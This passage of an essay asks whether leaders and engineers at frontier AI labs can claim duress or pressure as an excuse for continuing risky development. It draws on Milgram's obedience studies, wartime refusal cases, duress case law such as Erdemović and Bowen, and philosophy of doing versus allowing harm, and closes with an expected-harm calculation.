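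Trapp's offer was exceptional, but refusing a killing order seems to have been less dangerous than many defendants later claimed. David Kitterman, a historian at Northern Arizona University, searched for Germans who had refused to execute Jews, hostages, partisans or prisoners of war. In a 1995 talk covered in Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*, he said that he had found 135 cases involving individuals or groups, and that nobody in them had died for refusing, though the German army passed some 50,000 death sentences, some for offences as minor as stealing mail. Kitterman's search could have missed people who were shot for refusing, since they would have left fewer traces than those who survived to describe it. But Browning noted that lawyers for accused killers had every reason to find such a case, and none had documented one in forty-five years.

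People who refused orders could survive and still be punished. Klaus Hornig, an officer and a devout Catholic, refused in November 1941 to execute 780 Soviet prisoners. He cited the paragraph of the military code that let soldiers refuse an illegal order, and he taught his men that they could do the same. According to Deseret News, Hornig ended up in a concentration camp after a court-martial that lasted years, and orders for his execution were on their way when the camp was liberated. Because he had also protested and encouraged others to refuse, his experience suggests that open opposition could bring much harsher punishment than quiet withdrawal.

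Officers given the same order sometimes responded differently. *Ordinary Soldiers*, from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, describes how a German battalion commander told his three company commanders in October 1941 to kill all the Jewish civilians in their areas. One complied at once, and another reportedly refused. The third tried to ignore the order, but when it was repeated in writing, he told his first sergeant to carry out the shootings and withdrew to his office. A German court later tried him and the sergeant for murder. Three men are far too few to show how often officers refuse such orders, but their different responses suggest that the commanders had some choice.

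### Doubts about the laboratory evidence

Many of Milgram's participants may have suspected the shocks were fake. His assistant, Taketo Murata, compared the shock levels participants gave with how firmly they believed the learner was in pain, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found it in the archive and re-examined it. In 18 of the 23 versions, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those with doubts. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, adds that the data came from 656 questionnaires and that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

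Suspicion probably explains only some of the obedience. People filled in the questionnaires after the event, when those who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say they had never been fooled. In the 1963 study, the men rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on average on a 14-point scale. Some also trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, which is hard to explain if they thought the experiment was a hoax.

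Participants in Milgram's obedience experiments who believed the shocks were real may have refused more often. If so, an AI lab leader who says he takes the danger seriously is in an awkward position, because he might be expected to be firmer too. He can fairly reply that the participants heard what sounded like a man suffering in the next room, while he faces a risk that may never materialise.

A more general complaint is that Milgram was looking for obedience. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) uses archival work to argue that Milgram adjusted the procedure until compliance was high, and that his teaching film played down the resistance. On this evidence, nobody should treat 65 per cent as the natural rate at which people give way.

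Some newer studies avoid deception. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, participants receive orders to give another person electric shocks that they know are real. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* covers 53 military officer cadets who received repeated orders to shock someone. Every cadet refused at least once, but only six refused more than 90% of the time. In each of two runs, slightly under two-thirds refused on at least 10% of the trials. Civilians refused somewhat more. Most people in these studies obeyed some orders and refused others, a pattern that an experiment measuring only a single breaking point cannot detect.

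### Persisting for the sake of a mission

Milgram listed the study's "worthy purpose" among the reasons for obedience. The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher made this idea central. They argue that participants who continued were "engaged followers" who identified with the scientific project and its leader, and so came to see the shocks as an unpleasant duty. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* describes an analysis showing that many participants were proud of having contributed to the research.

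The prompts provide some of the best evidence for this view. Burger and his colleagues examined recordings of his replication and found that no one continued after the fourth prompt, a direct order ("You have no other choice"), although appeals to the needs of the experiment had often worked. Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith also asked psychologists and students to estimate how much participants in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner, and compared these ratings with the rates of obedience.

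Other researchers have found less support in the archive for engaged followership, the idea that participants obeyed because they were committed to the experiment. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that the experimenter recorded immediately after the sessions. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, they found little sign of engaged followership and considerable doubt that anyone had been seriously harmed. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 136 session recordings by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. None of the fully obedient participants followed the memory test's procedure correctly throughout. They broke its rules in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, while those who eventually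 refused had broken them in 30.6 per cent. People devoted to the science might have taken more care with the procedure. But stress could also explain the mistakes, and a recording cannot show what a person was trying to achieve. Commitment to the experiment is probably one of several causes of obedience.

Nobody has run these experiments inside an AI company, so how they apply to one has to be inferred. Frontier labs recruit people who believe in a purpose, such as curing diseases or making sure a careful developer gets to powerful AI first. If Haslam and Reicher are even partly right, many employees who have doubts will carry on without being threatened, because they think the project is good. Their motive may be harder for them to question than fear of a boss, because it would feel like conscience.

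Belief in the mission would weaken a plea of duress, because a person who continues for that reason is not giving way to a threat. But a mission can also help people refuse. An employee who joined a lab because it promised caution has a reason, in the company's own terms, to object when the lab becomes careless.

### What the numbers show

These studies give a strong reason to reject the descriptive reading, which sets the standard by what most people do. Three-quarters of the Amsterdam students wrote a misleading letter because a stranger asked them to. At least four-fifths of the policemen assigned to shoot at Józefów went on shooting, although their commander had shown that he would release men who asked. The descriptive reading would excuse both groups because most of their members acted this way, and almost nobody would accept that excuse.

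Participants in Milgram's experiments complied most often when somebody else gave the shocks. They were further from the harm in that version, but the experimenter pressed them no harder. A standard based on what most people do would excuse these participants most readily, so a company could make its staff more excusable by dividing the work until nobody felt responsible for the result.

In each of the 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment that Haslam and colleagues combined, at least a few people refused to continue. They were ordinary volunteers, and for most of them refusing meant a brief, awkward exchange with the experimenter. This suggests that it is reasonable to expect ordinary people to refuse when the consequences are bearable. It isn't proof, because the people who refused may have found it easier than others would.

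The differences between versions of Milgram's experiment strengthen the evidence. In the standard version, 15 of 40 people refused. When two fellow teachers refused first, 36 of 40 did. Milgram recruited much the same kind of volunteer each time, so the second group was presumably no braver than the first. Those who gave way when alone did fail, but most of them probably had the capacity to resist and could have refused in better company.

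Milgram's experiment was very different from a career in an AI lab. His participants had about an hour, and he pointed out that the conflict came on within minutes and that they had no chance to talk it over with anyone. An executive can take months over a decision and consult colleagues, lawyers and friends, so in that respect we can expect more of executives than of Milgram's participants.

In other respects we should perhaps expect less. The volunteer could walk out, keep his money and never see the experimenter again, whereas a researcher who refuses may lose her income, her friends at work and the project she has built her life around. Career pressure also continues, so a person who resists it once has to keep resisting. The steps are small, too. Someone who has just given 300 volts will struggle to explain what is wrong with 315, and a researcher who helped to train the last model may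 find it equally hard to say why the next one is different. Battalion 101 is the closest of these cases in length, since its men went on killing for more than a year, and Browning found that most of them grew used to it. No experiment has followed people through years of such pressure, so we cannot use the experimental rates to predict how many researchers or executives would hold out. People who have resigned from AI labs or spoken out against them provide more direct evidence, but we don't know how many others wanted to do the same and didn't.

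## The person's situation, temperament and role

The Model Penal Code compares a defendant with a person of reasonable firmness "in his situation", so the test depends on which of the defendant's traits count as part of his situation. If only external circumstances count, such as a gunman and a locked door, a frail man of eighty has to resist as well as an athlete of twenty-five. But counting the defendant's whole character would include cowardice, which would give every coward an excuse.

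### Tangible facts and temperament

According to their Commentary, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Johnson* (1992), the Code's drafters treated "stark, tangible factors" such as size, strength, age and health as relevant to whether a defendant has an excuse, but not temperament. They were unwilling to vary the standard with each person's capacity to meet it, except for someone with "a disability that is both gross and verifiable".

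Part of the reason is that jurors can see that a defendant is small or old, but have little except his own word as evidence that he is unusually timid. Also, a standard of firmness that drops to match each person's own firmness is no longer a standard.

A person's history with the one who threatens her counts as a tangible factor. Trisha Wood, a defendant in the Portland case, testified that the head of the ring had put dynamite in her housemate's mouth and, after Wood's third attempt to escape, a gun in Wood's. The judges accepted that a fear that would otherwise be irrational may be well grounded in someone with that experience. They would not count a special vulnerability to fear if the threatener had done nothing to produce it, although it could lower the sentence. They also thought that gender, which the drafters had not listed, sometimes matters.

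According to Vitiello's *Defining the Reasonable Person in the Criminal Law*, the drafters deliberately left some cases to the courts, which have not been consistent in deciding which traits the reasonable person shares with the accused.

### The English and Canadian tests

English judges use a fuller version of the reasonable-firmness standard. In the 1981 case *Regina v Graham (Paul)*, the Court of Appeal told juries to imagine "a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the characteristics of the defendant", but it did not say which characteristics to include.

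In *R v Bowen* (1996), the England and Wales Court of Appeal listed which of a defendant's characteristics a jury may consider. Cecil Bowen, a taxi driver, had visited electrical shops about forty times, obtained some £20,000 of credit, and mostly failed to pay. He said that two men had threatened to petrol-bomb him and his family unless he got the goods for them. A defence psychologist put his IQ at 68 and found him abnormally suggestible, though the prosecution's expert thought he might be faking. The trial judge told the jury to consider only his age and sex, and the appeal judges upheld the conviction. They held that juries may consider age, pregnancy, serious physical disability, recognised psychiatric conditions and possibly sex. Juries may not consider that the defendant is more "pliable, vulnerable, timid or susceptible to threats" than a normal person, or any weakness he brought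 on himself through drink or drugs. Pliability is excluded because, as an earlier court explained, it is "a contradiction in terms" to ask how a firm person would react and then give that person a pliable character.

The items on the list are there for different reasons. A pregnant woman has more to lose because she also fears for her unborn child. A disabled man may be less able to protect himself. Youth and psychiatric illness can weaken a person's power to resist. So English law sometimes accepts less firmness, but only from people in a recognisable category whose members are generally less able to resist. Running an AI company doesn't put anyone in such a category.

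Bowen's lawyer also argued that his client's low IQ might have made it harder for him to seek police protection. The judges replied that low intelligence, short of mental impairment, does not make people less courageous. This may be true, but it does not answer the lawyer's point that Bowen might not have seen a way out.

Aytach Hasan, a driver for an escort agency, broke into a house with a knife and tried to steal the contents of a safe. He said that a violent drug dealer had threatened his family. According to the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), the trial judge asked the jury how a reasonable person of Hasan's "age and background" would have acted, and told them "you are not expected to imagine a saint". The jury convicted him. When the case reached the Lords, Lord Bingham favoured "tightening rather than relaxing" the conditions for duress. Ireland's Law Reform Commission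 (2006) lists the resulting limits, including a requirement that the defendant's perceptions and conduct both be reasonable.

Canadian judges take more account of the accused's personal characteristics. Nicole Ryan's husband had threatened to kill her and their daughter, and she agreed to pay a hit man $25,000 to kill him. The hit man was an undercover policeman. In *R. v. Ryan* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that she could not rely on duress, because her husband had not threatened her to make her commit a crime. The court stopped the prosecution anyway, because trying her again would have been unfair, and used the case to restate the law. Its "modified objective standard" imagines a reasonable person in the same situation, with the same personal characteristics and experience. Judges use it to decide whether the accused had a safe way out and whether the response was proportionate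 to the threat, though the accused must still put up "a normal resistance".

A Canadian textbook chapter, *Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress*, warns that tailoring the reasonable person in this way could blur the difference between objective and subjective standards. An editorial in the Criminal Law Quarterly, *The Duress Mess* (2013), concludes that the judgment made a complicated area of law worse. The Canadian approach is better than the English one in one respect, though, because Canadian courts consider a person's "ability to perceive a reasonable alternative", which Bowen's lawyer wanted the judges to consider. A person's ability to see and act is separate from her firmness, so a fair test can adjust for that ability without requiring less firmness.

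This suggests a way to sort facts that no court has considered. We can imagine a person of fixed, reasonable firmness and change one fact about her position. If the change gives her more to lose by resisting, or fewer ways to resist, the fact belongs to her situation. If it only makes her care more about the same loss, or give way to it sooner, the fact belongs to her temperament.

### Sorting the facts about lab leaders

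| Fact about the leader | Circumstance or temperament | Effect on the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Personal wealth | Circumstance | Weakens it, since losing the job does less damage |
| Outside job offers | Circumstance | Weaken it, since leaving is easier |
| Information | Circumstance | Knowing the danger weakens it; not knowing what rivals will do may strengthen it |
| Control over staff and money | Circumstance | Weakens it, since the leader has more ways to resist |
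| Dependence on investors | Circumstance | Strengthens it, less so if the leader chose the dependence |
| Ambition | Temperament | None |
| Rivalry | Temperament, though a rival's conduct is a circumstance | None from the wish to win |
| Conviction that one's own lab is the most responsible | A belief, which counts only if it is reasonable | Supports a justification more than an excuse |

Dependence on investors is a real circumstance, because investors who can dismiss a chief executive limit what he can do. But most leaders helped set the terms on which they raised money, and English judges ignore weakness that a defendant brought on himself. A founder who gave up control of his company to speed up work on technology he already thought was dangerous can't rely much on the resulting pressure. An executive who joined later and inherited the same investors has a better case, although she could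 have asked about them before she took the job.

Holding an ambitious executive to ordinary firmness is as fair as holding a timid taxi driver to it. Leaving out ambition may seem harsh, because ambition is so common among people who start companies, and a very ambitious man may suffer more from coming second than most people would from losing their jobs. But Bowen may also have suffered more from threats than most people would, and his suggestibility did not count. Counting ambition would also be perverse, since it would most readily excuse the people who most wanted to win.

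Rivalry is harder to classify because the word covers both a feeling and a fact. Suppose a competitor releases a better model and customers begin to leave. A firm person with no wish to beat anyone would still have to deal with the lost revenue, so the release is part of the leader's situation. The leader may also loathe the person who runs the other company and be unable to bear losing to him. That is temperament, and we can discount it by asking what someone indifferent to the contest would have done with the same customers leaving.

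The last row, a leader's conviction that his lab is the most responsible, is neither a fact about his position nor a trait like timidity. Courts face the same problem when a defendant is wrong about a threat, and both the English and the Canadian judges require the belief to be reasonable. One reason to doubt the leader's conviction is that people at several labs believe the same about their own, and they cannot all be right. The belief is also comfortable, since it lets him see staying in the race as a public service. A reasonable leader would therefore look for evidence that could prove him wrong, such as outsiders' comparisons of how the labs test their models and respond to bad results.

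Even if a conviction of this kind is well founded, it is weak evidence that he could not have been expected to resist. It supports a choice-of-evils argument, which does not depend on his firmness.

### The soldier's standard in Erdemović

Circumstances change what a firm person would do. A role might also raise the amount of firmness that others may require. The best-known legal decision on this question concerns a massacre, which is unlike anything that happens in a company, but the judges had to state explicitly whether a person's occupation changes the standard.

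In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army attacked Srebrenica, an enclave in eastern Bosnia. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, soldiers separated the Muslim men from the women and children, took them to various sites and executed them. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in that army, took part in killing about 1,200 people at one site. He said that he had at first refused and that his commander had threatened to kill him. He pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court, which sentenced him in 1996 to ten years in prison.

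In October 1997 the appeal judges split three to two over duress, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal. The majority held that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. A majority also found that Erdemović had not understood his plea, so he had to enter a new one. He pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime rather than a crime against humanity, and received a five-year sentence.

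In *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah*, McDonald and Vohrah (1997), two of the three judges in the majority, rely mainly on a flat rule. They call it an "absolute moral postulate" that does not depend on what a reasonable person would do. They argue that the laws of war exist to protect the weak from armed men, that commanders have often threatened soldiers who were reluctant to kill, and that a defence of duress would help those commanders get their way. They also reject an exception for victims who would have died anyway, the ground on which an Italian court had acquitted a man who organised an execution.

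McDonald and Vohrah also expect soldiers to resist threats more firmly than civilians do, at least when a soldier's own life is in danger. They argue that anyone who becomes a soldier must have envisaged dying violently for the cause. The test is therefore what one may expect of an ordinary soldier.

The two dissenting judges thought duress could be a complete defence, even to killing, under strict conditions. The conditions in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997) include an immediate threat to life or limb, no adequate way of averting it, and a crime that is not disproportionate to the threat. The last condition will rarely hold when a soldier kills to save himself, but it might if his refusal could not have saved anyone. *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Stephen* (1997) also gives weight to whether the accused had any real power to save the victims.

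The dissenters worried that the law would require martyrdom. McDonald and Vohrah reply that convicting a person is not the same as expecting him to be a hero, because a court can reduce his sentence, in some cases to nothing. This reply is persuasive about punishment but less so about blame. Someone who did all that anyone could fairly ask would still be convicted of murder or a war crime, and a light sentence would not clear him of blame.

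The argument from occupation is more useful for judging executives because it is limited to the dangers that come with the job. A soldier owes extra firmness against the dangers of soldiering. Nothing in McDonald and Vohrah's reasoning suggests that he should also be unusually firm about losing his savings, and they are careful to speak of threats to his own life rather than to his child's. The dangers of starting a company are commercial, and founders know from the beginning that they may lose customers, investors, control or the whole business. If choosing an occupation raises the firmness a person owes against its ordinary hazards, lab leaders owe more firmness than other people against commercial pressure, which is the kind they most often describe.

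### Roles in German law and in Gardner's theory

Section 35(1) of the German Criminal Code contains a similar idea. It excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or freedom that cannot be averted in another way. The danger may threaten that person, a relative or somebody else close to them. The excuse is unavailable if, in the circumstances, the person could be expected to accept the danger, for example because they caused it or were in a "special legal relationship". Lawyers usually take that phrase to cover people with a duty to face danger for the public, such as soldiers, police officers and firefighters.

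The section still allows a reduced sentence for someone who caused the danger, but not for someone who had to accept it because of a special legal relationship. That exclusion is stricter than the view of McDonald and Vohrah, who denied soldiers the defence but relied on lighter sentences to keep the result fair.

A lab leader is not in a special legal relationship of this kind. No statute requires him to face danger for the public, and losing a market is not a danger to life, limb or freedom anyway. The other example fits founders better, because they helped to cause the pressure, and the German approach treats that as a reason to expect them to bear more of it. Both of the section's examples raise the more general question of whether one could fairly expect this person to put up with this danger. A moral judge can ask that about an executive without finding a statute that covers him.

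In *The Gist of Excuses* (1998), the legal philosopher John Gardner argued that a person has an excuse when she lived up to what others were entitled to expect of her, for example in courage, self-control or loyalty. Showing that she acted out of character does not excuse her. This explains why temperament does not count, since a coward who runs away acts in character and still has no excuse. A brave woman who gives way to a terrible threat may have one because she was as brave as anyone could ask. Gardner also thought that these expectations vary with people's roles, so a police officer who flees from a man with a knife may fall short even though a passer-by who did the same would not.

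Roles come with bad expectations as well as good ones. A gang expects its members to be loyal, and some investors expect a chief executive to put growth first. If any expectation could set the standard, a leader who gave in to his investors would be excused because he had lived up to his role. Gardner's theory can avoid this result because he meant expectations that people are entitled to have. Investors may be entitled to expect hard work and honest accounts from an executive, but it doesn't follow that they are entitled to expect him to endanger outsiders for their benefit.

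A role can also add duties without requiring more firmness. An auditor has a duty to report fraud that a shopkeeper doesn't, but if a gunman ordered each of them to sign a false document, nobody would require more courage of the auditor. Standing up to clients is much of an auditor's purpose, however, so one who gives in when a client threatens to hire another firm has failed at the job. If part of a role's purpose is to withstand a certain kind of pressure, the role requires more firmness against that kind only.

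### Reasons to ask more of lab leaders

Lab leaders chose their positions, whereas many soldiers may have been conscripted or had no other way to earn a living. Courts treat choice as important when a defendant exposed himself to threats, but they disagree about how much he must have known. LCCSA's *R v Hasan (2005)* (2005), a case note for defence solicitors, records that in England it is enough that he ought reasonably to have foreseen the risk. In Canada he must actually have known that coercion was a possible result. A leader of a frontier lab would fail either test, because competition in the industry is obvious. But these rules remove the defence altogether, and they are for people who joined criminals. A more moderate conclusion is fairer for a lawful business. A leader who chose a competitive position may not treat ordinary competition as an unforeseen misfortune.

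High pay is a weaker reason than people suppose for requiring an executive to withstand more pressure. Film stars also earn millions, and nobody thinks they owe unusual courage. High pay would matter if part of it were payment for bearing pressure, but nobody has divided up an executive's salary in that way. Pay does make a person richer, but the table already lists wealth as a circumstance that makes resistance easier, so treating pay as a separate reason for a higher standard would count the same wealth twice.

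Counting a leader's power as a reason to expect more firmness also risks some double counting, since control over staff and money already gives the leader more ways to resist. But the public and most employees cannot stop a training run. If the few who can stop it are no firmer than average, nobody else can make up for their weakness. The people who depend on them can reasonably want them to be firmer, just as a ship's passengers can want a captain who is steadier in a storm than they are.

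Much the same applies to knowledge. Leaders see test results before the public does, and sometimes the public never sees them. An outsider who hasn't seen the results may honestly underestimate the danger in a way that a leader can't.

The best reason to expect firmness from AI lab leaders is that some of them have said publicly that the danger is grave and that careful people should therefore be at the frontier. Amodei has defended Anthropic this way. Anyone who makes this argument is partly promising to be firm, because a developer who is careful only until care requires sacrifice is no better than the rivals he warns about. Other people also rely on the claim. Engineers choose the lab because of it, and officials may feel less need to intervene. Someone who sits in a lifeguard's chair takes on a similar responsibility, even without a contract, because swimmers who see him there stop watching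 the water themselves.

The firmness a leader owes depends mostly on what he knows rather than on what he says. Two executives who have read the same test results owe the same firmness on that account, even if only one of them speaks publicly. Speaking adds to what a leader owes only when it invites others to rely on his caution, so a leader who warns of the danger without claiming that his own company can be trusted with it takes on little extra. This answers the objection that the standard punishes candour by demanding less of leaders who say nothing.

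### Objections to a higher standard

Soldiers, doctors and police officers learn what their roles require through training, oaths and codes, and from colleagues who have faced the same choices. Running a frontier lab requires no licence or oath, and there is no settled opinion about when a leader must stop. It seems unfair to blame someone for falling short of a standard that nobody had stated when they took the job.

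This objection is serious when the right course is unclear. A leader who honestly could not tell whether a test result was bad enough to delay a release should not be blamed merely because others would have set a different threshold. The objection is much less convincing when the leader has set the threshold himself. Many labs have published safety policies specifying which results would make them pause, and an executive who ignores his own company's policy had ample notice. The moral duties of a role also generally do not depend on a written code, as parents had a duty to protect their children long before any statute required it.

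Lab leaders also have duties to their staff and investors, and directors have legal duties to the company. A soldier who refuses an order mostly risks himself, but a chief executive who halts a project may put hundreds of employees out of work and lose money for pension funds, none of whom agreed to take that risk. McDonald and Vohrah limited the extra fortitude they asked of soldiers to cases where the soldiers' own lives were in danger. By the same reasoning, a leader should withstand threats to his own fortune and position more firmly than most people would, but it is less clear that he must be equally firm when other people's livelihoods are at risk.

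A lab leader's duties to staff and investors explain why resisting pressure is painful, but they don't make it unreasonable to require. Investors in a risky company have accepted that they may lose their money, whereas the people a dangerous model could harm haven't accepted any risk. A factory owner who keeps an unsafe boiler running to save jobs has a sympathetic motive, but the neighbours would still be right to demand that he shut it down.

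The remaining objection is that a higher standard turns into a demand for heroism. In a South African judgment that McDonald and Vohrah discuss, a judge wrote that only people with "the quality of heroism" deliberately give their lives for others, and that the law may ask no more of a defendant than of an average person. The objection has less force here because the heroism in that passage means dying, while a lab leader who resists may lose money, office, friends and the work of many years. Those are heavy losses for someone who has built little else. But people in less glamorous jobs have to risk such losses when an employer asks them to falsify a record, and if an accountant with a mortgage has a duty to refuse, it is hard to call a wealthy executive's refusal heroic.

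The objection would succeed against a standard that required extra firmness from lab leaders against every kind of threat. Suppose a government threatened to imprison a chief executive, or somebody threatened her children, unless the company released a model. Her job gives no reason to require more courage of her than of anyone else facing the same threat. It is fair to expect more firmness from lab leaders against commercial pressure and the loss of their own money and standing, because they chose a position that exposes them to those things and asked others to trust them in it. Against other threats, they need only show ordinary reasonable firmness.

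### Whether a junior engineer owes more

An engineer two years out of university, who writes code for training runs, also chose her job and may be paid several times what her friends earn. But most of the other reasons for a higher standard don't apply to her. She cannot stop a run. She may know one part of the system well but very little about the tests that would show whether the whole system is dangerous. Unless she has spoken publicly, nobody outside the company relies on her caution. Even if she signed *Pacing the Frontier*, she committed herself only to wanting the means to slow down later.

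She is also less responsible than a founder for the pressure that she and her colleagues are under, because if she had turned the job down, the company would have hired someone else, though that doesn't make her contribution harmless.

The majority in *Erdemović* held an ordinary soldier to the soldier's standard even though he had almost no power over the operation, but their reasoning does not extend to the engineer. Their rule covers people who kill innocent civilians with their own hands, which any soldier with a rifle can do. Low rank did not excuse Erdemović because he pulled the trigger himself. The engineer's work is several steps away from any harm, and other people will decide whether the model is trained further or released.

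A junior engineer generally owes only ordinary firmness, but she should still refuse, as anybody should, if a manager tells her to delete a worrying test result. A higher standard could apply to her in a narrow area if the company gave her a role that exists to withstand pressure. Suppose her job is to decide whether a model has passed a safety test, and a manager with a launch date wants her to say that it has. She is then in the auditor's position, whatever her age or salary, because colleagues who never see the raw results depend on her to resist. The company in turn has a duty to make resisting bearable, for example by letting her report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. If it gave her the responsibility without such protection, that circumstance counts in her favour.

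## The harm risked and the cost of resisting

People might forgive an engineer who backdated an expense claim to avoid losing her job. Most would expect her to lose the same job rather than hide evidence that a model is dangerous, because the harm to others is far greater. What she would lose by refusing also matters. If somebody threatened to kill her son unless she hid the evidence, far fewer people would blame her for giving way.

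### How duress law weighs harm against cost

The Model Penal Code's section on duress does not mention proportion, but the firmness clause makes it relevant. In *Duress, Demanding Heroism and Proportionality*, Chiesa (2008) quotes the legal scholar Paul Robinson, who thinks a person of reasonable firmness resists more strongly when the crime is more serious. A law-abiding man might give in to a threat if told to commit forgery, yet withstand the same threat if told to kill someone. Joshua Dressler writes that society may expect more moral strength from a person told to kill a hundred children than from one told to kill a single child. George Fletcher argues that if enough lives are at stake, we could properly expect someone to resist a threat to his own life.

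Chiesa tests this idea with three invented cases. Angel kills a stranger because a man has threatened to kill his son. Jerry, an explosives expert, helps to bomb a government building to save his own life, and more than a hundred people die. Jack, a nuclear physicist, helps to detonate a bomb over Los Angeles because a man has threatened to kill his family, and over half a million people die. Chiesa sees good arguments for letting Angel plead duress and thinks Jerry's case is closer. There are compelling reasons to reject Jack's plea, provided he could have prevented the explosion by refusing.

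This test is looser than the one for necessity, because duress can excuse a person who did more harm than he avoided, if the difference is not too large. Bustos and Hormazábal, two Spanish commentators whom Chiesa cites, deny the excuse when the harm caused is "disproportionately greater" than the harm avoided.

Courts have sometimes demanded more. Cassese describes a war crimes trial at Lüneburg in 1946, in which Gustav Jepsen said that a petty officer had threatened to shoot him unless he helped to shoot internees. The judge-advocate, who advised the court on the law, said first that the threatened harm must be "far far greater" than the harm of obeying, and then that it must be "on balance greater". Under either test, a man who shot two prisoners to save his own life would be guilty, and duress would hardly differ from necessity. At the ICTY, the tribunal that tried Dražen Erdemović, Judge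 Li joined the majority against him but, like Cassese, required in general only that the harm done not be disproportionate to the threat. Many legal systems, including England's, do not allow duress as a defence to killing an innocent person.

None of these lawyers says exactly how far the harm risked may exceed the cost of resisting, but a lab leader's case is extreme on both counts. He stands to lose a position or a company, while Jack stood to lose his family, and the catastrophe that several leaders say they fear would be far worse than Jack's bomb. The leader's best reply is that his model, unlike Jack's bomb, is not certain to kill people.

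### What a person must bear to avoid harming others

Moral philosophers usually hold that we must accept a greater loss to avoid doing harm than to avoid allowing it. Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm*, imagines a boulder rushing towards Bob. You may refuse to block it with your car if doing so would kill you, but you may not push the boulder towards Bob to save yourself.

Doing harm is not the same as being active. In the 3:16 AM interview *On doing and allowing harm*, Woollard explains that someone who cancels a direct debit to a charity does something but only allows harm, because the money was hers. By the same reasoning, an executive cannot say that he merely failed to stop a training run, because the run is his company's act and his staff carry it out on his authority. If he stops and a competitor then builds something dangerous, he has at most allowed the harm.

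Philosophers disagree about whether a cost to yourself can ever make it permissible to kill. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes three positions:

- Your own costs are irrelevant to the duty not to kill. Judith Jarvis Thomson, Helen Frowe and Victor Tadros hold this view. Tadros, in the lecture *Duress and Duty* (2013), discussed duress as a defence to murder through the Erdemović case.
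- Your own costs count against every duty, but the duty not to kill is so strong that they almost never outweigh it. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves a hundred lives, and that you may count your own life as ten. Saving yourself would then never be enough.
- Your own costs count against some duties not to harm and not others. Some philosophers think you may divert a runaway trolley away from yourself even though it will kill a bystander, because you only foresee the death. Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm deny that you may throw the bystander in front of it.

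The last position is the most favourable to lab leaders, since none of them intends to kill anybody. But the examples that make it attractive are about people who would otherwise die. Few philosophers, if any, are likely to think you may send the trolley towards a bystander to protect the value of your shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the duty not to lie can require you to give up money.

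These positions are about what is permissible, and someone who acts impermissibly may still have an excuse. But if a duty plainly requires people to accept a certain kind of loss, the prospect of that loss is a poor excuse for breaking it.

The way a cost arises may also matter. Woollard is inclined to think that you would not have to break your own legs to save a child, partly because it would be very difficult to do. She thinks it makes a difference whether the cost comes upfront or is a side effect. The costs of stopping a training run are mostly side effects. The executive gives an instruction, and over the following months customers leave and investors complain. That is unpleasant, but he doesn't have to overcome the kind of revulsion that would stop most people from breaking their own legs.

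A leader might also say that he has already given up enough. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. On some theories, people who have sacrificed a lot to help others may refuse further sacrifices that would otherwise be required of them. But this reasoning applies only to duties to help. A man who has given half his income to famine relief may keep the rest, but he may not dump waste in a river to recover some of the money.

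### Whether a risk demands less than a certain harm

Every driver has a small chance of killing a pedestrian, but nobody thinks a driver must give up her job to avoid the commute. If she knew that today's drive would kill a child, she would have to stay at home, even if she lost her job. We therefore usually have to give up less to avoid risking a harm than to avoid certainly causing it, and the obvious way to allow for this is to multiply the harm by its probability.

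Driving is acceptable partly because the probability of harm is low, but also because pedestrians benefit from the roads, many of them drive too, and the law sets speed limits and requires insurance. The people whom frontier AI puts at risk may also benefit from it, perhaps enormously, but nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk, and few binding rules limit it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a June report in which OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. If OpenAI is right, a company that adds to the risk before governments have set those rules lacks the sort of permission a driver has.

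An executive has to decide before anybody knows the result, so we should judge his firmness by the risk he had reason to see at the time. Like a drunk driver who gets home safely, a leader whose model turns out to be harmless can have done something wrong without hurting anyone, and his luck is not a defence.

### An example with eight million expected deaths

Suppose approving a training run adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying the added probability by the number of deaths gives the expected number of additional deaths, which is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million. This is an average over possible outcomes, but the approval would most likely kill nobody.

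A researcher who refused to approve the run might lose her job, and an executive might lose shares worth a fortune. The worst case is a founder who would lose his company. We can generously assume that losing it would be as bad for him as dying, and that he may count his own life as much as thirty strangers' lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions ratios of twenty or thirty to one for very large sacrifices, but only in discussing when people may refuse to *help* others. His loss would then count as thirty deaths, and eight million is more than 250,000 times that. The two sides would balance if the run added a risk of only about four in a billion.

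One objection is that the 0.1 figure is invented, since we have no record of similar training runs from which to calculate how often they end in catastrophe. But the comparison holds even if the figure is much too high. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, the expected deaths would be 8,000, which still far outweighs the loss of a career. The comparison fails if the run reduces the total risk, because the expected deaths would then come from refusing. Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how developers build it. He may well be right, but that makes a developer's decisions more important.

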